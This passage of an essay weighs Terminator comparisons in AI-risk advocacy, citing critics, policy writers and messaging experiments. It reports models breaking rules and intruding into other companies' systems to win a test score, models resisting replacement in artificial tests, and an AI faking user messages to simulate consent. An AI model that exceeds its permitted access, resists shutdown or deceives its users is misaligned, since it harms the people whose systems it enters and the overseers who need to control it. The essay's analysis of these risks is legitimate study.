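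The essay's best point is that the critics misdescribe the films. The robots with a deep loathing for humanity that Piper describes are not in *The Terminator*. A character in the first film explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second film it fights back because its operators panic and try to pull the plug. That is close to the argument that a persistent agent will resist interference, which researchers call instrumental convergence. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which one of the machines calls humanity a plague. Yudkowsky remarked in 2001 that the enemy machines in the *Terminator* films have too little personality to count as evil.

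The essay argues that denying the likeness makes advocates less persuasive. An advocate who says the risk is nothing like *Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. The essay recommends admitting with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, then carrying on. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroid risk, in which *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* caught the public's attention just as work on tracking dangerous objects was winning support in Washington. But Ord's account begins with a real comet hitting Jupiter, which people had seen on the news before either film came out.

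A month later, Yglesias (2022) refined the essay's argument in *The case for Terminator analogies*. Most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, he wrote, so they take the comparison to mean that androids will start shooting people. The part that resembles the real concern, Skynet launching its missiles, happens almost entirely off screen. He suggested that a safety researcher who is asked "Like the Terminator?" at a party should answer "Basically!", rule out the androids, and explain Skynet.

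Yglesias also argued that because AI researchers who dismiss the danger complain about the film, researchers who take it seriously should embrace it. This argument is weak because those who dismiss the danger could be annoyed by the film whether the idea it spreads is true or false. He conceded that he didn't know whether it mattered much if the general public understood the problem.

Readers of the original essay objected that busy people decide within seconds whether an idea is worth considering, and that engineers and officials are especially likely to dismiss something that sounds like a film. One added that people might assume the advocate had got the worry from the film. Others said that the films spend hours on gunfights that people win and only a few minutes on Skynet, so viewers remember the wrong part. The blogger accepted much of this, withdrew a charge that denying the likeness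 was "fundamentally dishonest", and concluded that the disagreement was largely about audience, since a comparison that puts off a machine-learning engineer might still persuade a voter.

James Cameron is on the same side, for somewhat different reasons. Kellman and Bahr quote him saying in 2023 that "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger", because it leaves no way to de-escalate. In a 2025 interview with Rolling Stone, reported by GamesRadar+, he said that modern war may leave so little time for decisions that only a superintelligence could keep up, but that people might be smart enough to keep a human in the loop. While the blogger fears a machine that acts against its makers' wishes, Cameron mostly fears that governments will deliberately hand their weapons to a machine, as happens at the start of *WarGames*.

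### The comparison feature by feature

Both sides make claims about the films that can be checked, so it is worth going through them one at a time.

| Feature | *The Terminator* and its sequels | What researchers argue | Tests and incidents up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet judges that people threaten it | Interference is an obstacle to almost any goal | Models broke rules to finish a task, with no sign of hatred |
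| Body | Missiles, then humanoid robots | An internet connection is enough | Models broke into other companies' computers |
| Awakening | Skynet becomes self-aware, then attacks | Behaviour matters, not consciousness | Tests measure behaviour only |
| Speed | 25 days from going online to nuclear war | Disputed | Fast progress, spread over years and several companies |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet fights back | Likely in a capable system with a goal | Some models resisted in artificial tests; nobody reported it in July |
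| Human rivalry | Armed forces build Skynet to stay ahead | Competition discourages caution | Politicians cite China as a reason not to slow down |

The film portrays motive more accurately than its critics say. The models in the July intrusion were pursuing a good score and treated the barriers around the test as obstacles. Skynet's reasoning is similar, although its conclusion, extermination, is far more extreme than stealing the answers. The critics are right that audiences see malice, because a machine that hunts survivors through ruins appears to hate them, whatever the dialogue says.

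The comparison is weakest in suggesting that a dangerous AI would have a humanoid body. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a study of highly rated science-fiction films in which 74 of the 108 robots had a human shape, so the *Terminator* films are typical in this respect. Butterick, in *Domination*, calls the expectation of metal soldiers "the Skynet fallacy", because an intelligent machine would hardly waste resources on humanoid troops when more efficient methods exist. He quotes a US congressman who justified light regulation by saying that AI's dangers "do not include an army of evil robots". The remark illustrates the harm Piper had in mind. The congressman was probably right about the robots, but he did not address the danger from AI that has no body.

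Skynet's awakening matters less than either side sometimes suggests. In the script, a useful system becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, but researchers' arguments about AI risk don't depend on self-awareness. People who expect AI to become self-aware before it becomes dangerous may feel safe until they see signs of self-awareness, which may never appear.

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI could become dangerous. skluug calls the film a fairly faithful picture of the view, associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that a single system could become dangerous very quickly. Others expect a slower change involving many systems. Yampolskiy compares the slow version to a few degrees of global warming over a century, and the fast one to 100 degrees in a week. AI has improved quickly since 2022, but over years and at several companies at once, which doesn't much resemble Skynet's 25-day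 rise. This pattern doesn't rule out a sudden jump later if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two slower disasters in an influential post. Dylan Matthews of Vox retold them in an article headed "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews took the "influence" that AI systems seek in the second disaster to mean persuasion. Christiano commented that he had meant control over resources generally, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Matthews also wrote that people built Skynet to slaughter other people, which isn't the film's plot. He may have made both mistakes because he was looking for a contrast between the film and the research.

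The strongest argument against expecting AI to resist shutdown comes from *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that we associate intelligence with a drive to survive and dominate because intelligence helped our ancestors do both. AI systems did not go through natural selection and have no survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Even in animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals, and they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

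This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine must want power for its own sake. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on instinct. As Yglesias puts it, Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. The tests in which models resisted replacement also count against the strong version of the biological argument, since nobody had built in a wish to survive, though the situations were artificial. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so it can be hard to tell whether a model is pursuing a goal or continuing a familiar plot.

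Critics mention rivalry between states least, though the films handle it rather well. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but the third reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces would all keep building such systems for fear of one another, and if one country banned AI research, another would take the lead. Skynet even exploits the rivalry by firing at Russia, knowing that Russia's counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

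The war that follows is much less realistic. People and machines fight on roughly equal terms for decades, and people can win. Researchers who fear a superintelligence do not expect this, because a machine far cleverer than its opponents would not let them organise a resistance. The essay argues that this would make the real risk worse than *Terminator*, not unlike it. That may be true, but a viewer who takes the fight seriously could reasonably conclude that people should prepare weapons, whereas the researchers want safeguards in place before anyone builds the machine.

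### The charge of panic

Writers who favour light regulation object to the stories for another reason. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains it in an article reprinted in Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022). He borrows an observation from John Jordan, a business professor, that robots were described more widely before they went on sale than any other technology. Since most of the descriptions are grim, Thierer argues, they prepare the public to accept precautionary regulation, meaning rules that restrict an invention until someone proves it safe. He says society then loses the medicines, transport and growth the invention would have brought, a loss that films don't show. Talented people, he adds, may also avoid a field with such a bad reputation.

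Thierer's favourite example is nuclear power, where he follows the writer J. Storrs Hall in blaming regulators, activists, lawyers and a hostile press for stopping progress. He still wants some rules for AI, but would rely on industry standards, lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He thinks drones, driverless cars and medical software deserve more attention than superintelligence.

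Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the word "technopanic" to the AI warnings of 2023 and 2024. They define it as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Such a response could be entirely justified, so the label doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. *Waiting for Skynet*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, calls Skynet "a caricature" and says it is regrettable that the film's plot has gone from enjoyable kitsch to a subject of serious debate.

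Thierer's argument depends on the fear being unfounded and on the films having caused it. To support the first point, he wrote that the vast majority of experts saw no possibility of machines with human-equivalent knowledge any time soon. That claim has held up poorly, since ChatGPT came out within three months of the reprint and by 2026 models were hacking companies without human help.

There is also little evidence that science fiction has caused panic about AI. If it had, its most frequent viewers should be the most hostile to AI, but in the American and Polish surveys they were more favourable to it than other people. Thierer wrote that extreme fears had already inspired precautionary controls in the European Union, yet the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. His point that rules have costs which stories leave out is stronger, but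 it would hold even if fiction had no influence on views of AI.

Andrew Ng, who had dismissed California's SB 1047 as a response to "science-fiction risks", revised the argument in a 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He cited a large study by a British group in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and environmental damage did better, and he worried about what campaigners would try next. But if warnings of extinction fail, it is hard to see how films about extinction could be driving the public towards bad laws. Ng also blames the stalling of nuclear power on oil companies that paid to spread fear. Thierer blames a different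 culprit, but neither of them treats films as the main cause.

### The replies to Jacob Coxon

The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic had drawn about one million. Fortune attributed the difference to reach and political timing, since the argument was not obviously new.

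The passages of Coxon's post that reporters quoted did not mention a film, but his critics brought up *The Terminator*. Rich Lowry, a conservative columnist, opened The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) with a summary of Skynet's plot and ended by saying that we are not living in that story. Yudkowsky had predicted this in 2007, when he wrote that a good way to corrupt the debate would be to make people start by refuting *The Terminator*.

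Lowry thinks it unlikely that anyone who knows how The Terminator ends would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. This is a good argument for frightening stories, which may help to prevent what they describe. But the July models broke into systems they had not been put in charge of. Lowry does expect attacks on dangerous systems, but by criminals and terrorists using AI.

He also doubts that a chatbot which makes mistakes in basic maths could manage an apocalypse, and argues that an AI without physical agency could presumably be unplugged. Yampolskiy had included both "AI doesn't have a body" and "we can always just turn it off" in a list of common objections five years earlier. Unplugging did work in July, when OpenAI deactivated the prototype, but by then the models had already been inside other companies' systems. Lowry notes that Skynet turned on people after they tried to deactivate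 it. Researchers worry about the same motive, avoiding shutdown, but he doesn't apply it to his own proposal.

Lowry's last objection is that an agreement with China to slow down could not be trusted, and that the result would be Skynet "with Chinese characteristics". Coxon drew the opposite lesson from the same rivalry. He told Fox News that an arms race would be so disastrous that countries had no choice but to cooperate. The Daily Wire quoted the interview and treated his warning as hysteria. Coxon also used the phrase "basically out of science fiction". The two disagree about whether governments can check each other's compliance, and neither position depends on the film.

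Steven Greenhut's R Street Institute column *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) is less confident than its title. He describes asking an AI agent for advice and finding its flattery creepy. It also refused to correct a mistake about a book, even after he told it he was the author. He quotes a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that counted 1,664 real-world "loss of control incidents" in 2026. He says the report reads like the moment before Skynet becomes self-aware. In one incident, an AI inserted fake messages from its user into a conversation to simulate consent. This is deception and worth recording, but it is nowhere near loss of control as Bengio's review defines it.

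Greenhut's reason for calm is that he thinks governments would make things worse. He argues that legislatures struggling to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles can't control systems that even their creators don't understand. This argument is about the competence of regulators, and it would apply equally well if he thought the danger were severe. Forlini made the related complaint that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do.

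### Evidence on persuasion

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the disagreement between Piper and Yglesias. It would give three groups the same explanation of AI risk, then tell one group that the risk is like *The Terminator*, tell another that it is not, and tell the third nothing about the film. A reader of the 2022 essay suggested that advocates test their messages in roughly this way. The tests people have run since then address the question only indirectly.

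Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Matrix* and *Terminator* give people something familiar to picture when they hear about loss of control, but also leave them with the impression that a takeover belongs in the world of superhero villains. In October 2025 they showed Americans four messages at a time, drawn from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so nobody could rate everything highly. Existential risk came last. This shows that the subject is hard to make compelling, but they didn't compare messages with and without a film, so it doesn't show that mentioning one makes this harder. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, though such groups wouldn't obviously want a result that disappoints people who worry about extinction.

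An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested how the tone of warnings about extinction affected people's views. A fearful tone raised their sense of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. A hopeful tone raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think that regulation could work. *The Terminator* is a fearful comparison, so it may be better at alarming people than at getting them to back a law. The Delaware experiment also suggested that frightening messages raise alarm, since pictures of Skynet lowered support for AI only when people also read about the end of humanity.

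Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. The company tested a script about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the company replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which most participants had not heard of, and added an acknowledgment that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood.

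Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive and horrified many participants. They brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, episodes of *Star Trek* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which lorries and other machines attack people. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now sounded plausible.

This fits the 2022 essay's advice to admit how the idea sounds and go on. But the company changed two things at once and credits mostly the real incident. Focus groups are also small, and the script argued for regulation. Most likely, the films helped people understand the incident, which gave them a reason to stop treating the films as fantasy. If so, Piper may have been right about 2021, when advocates had no such incident to point to, and Yglesias's answer at the party may work better now.

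The choice of comparison may also affect legislation less than either of them assumed. Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.
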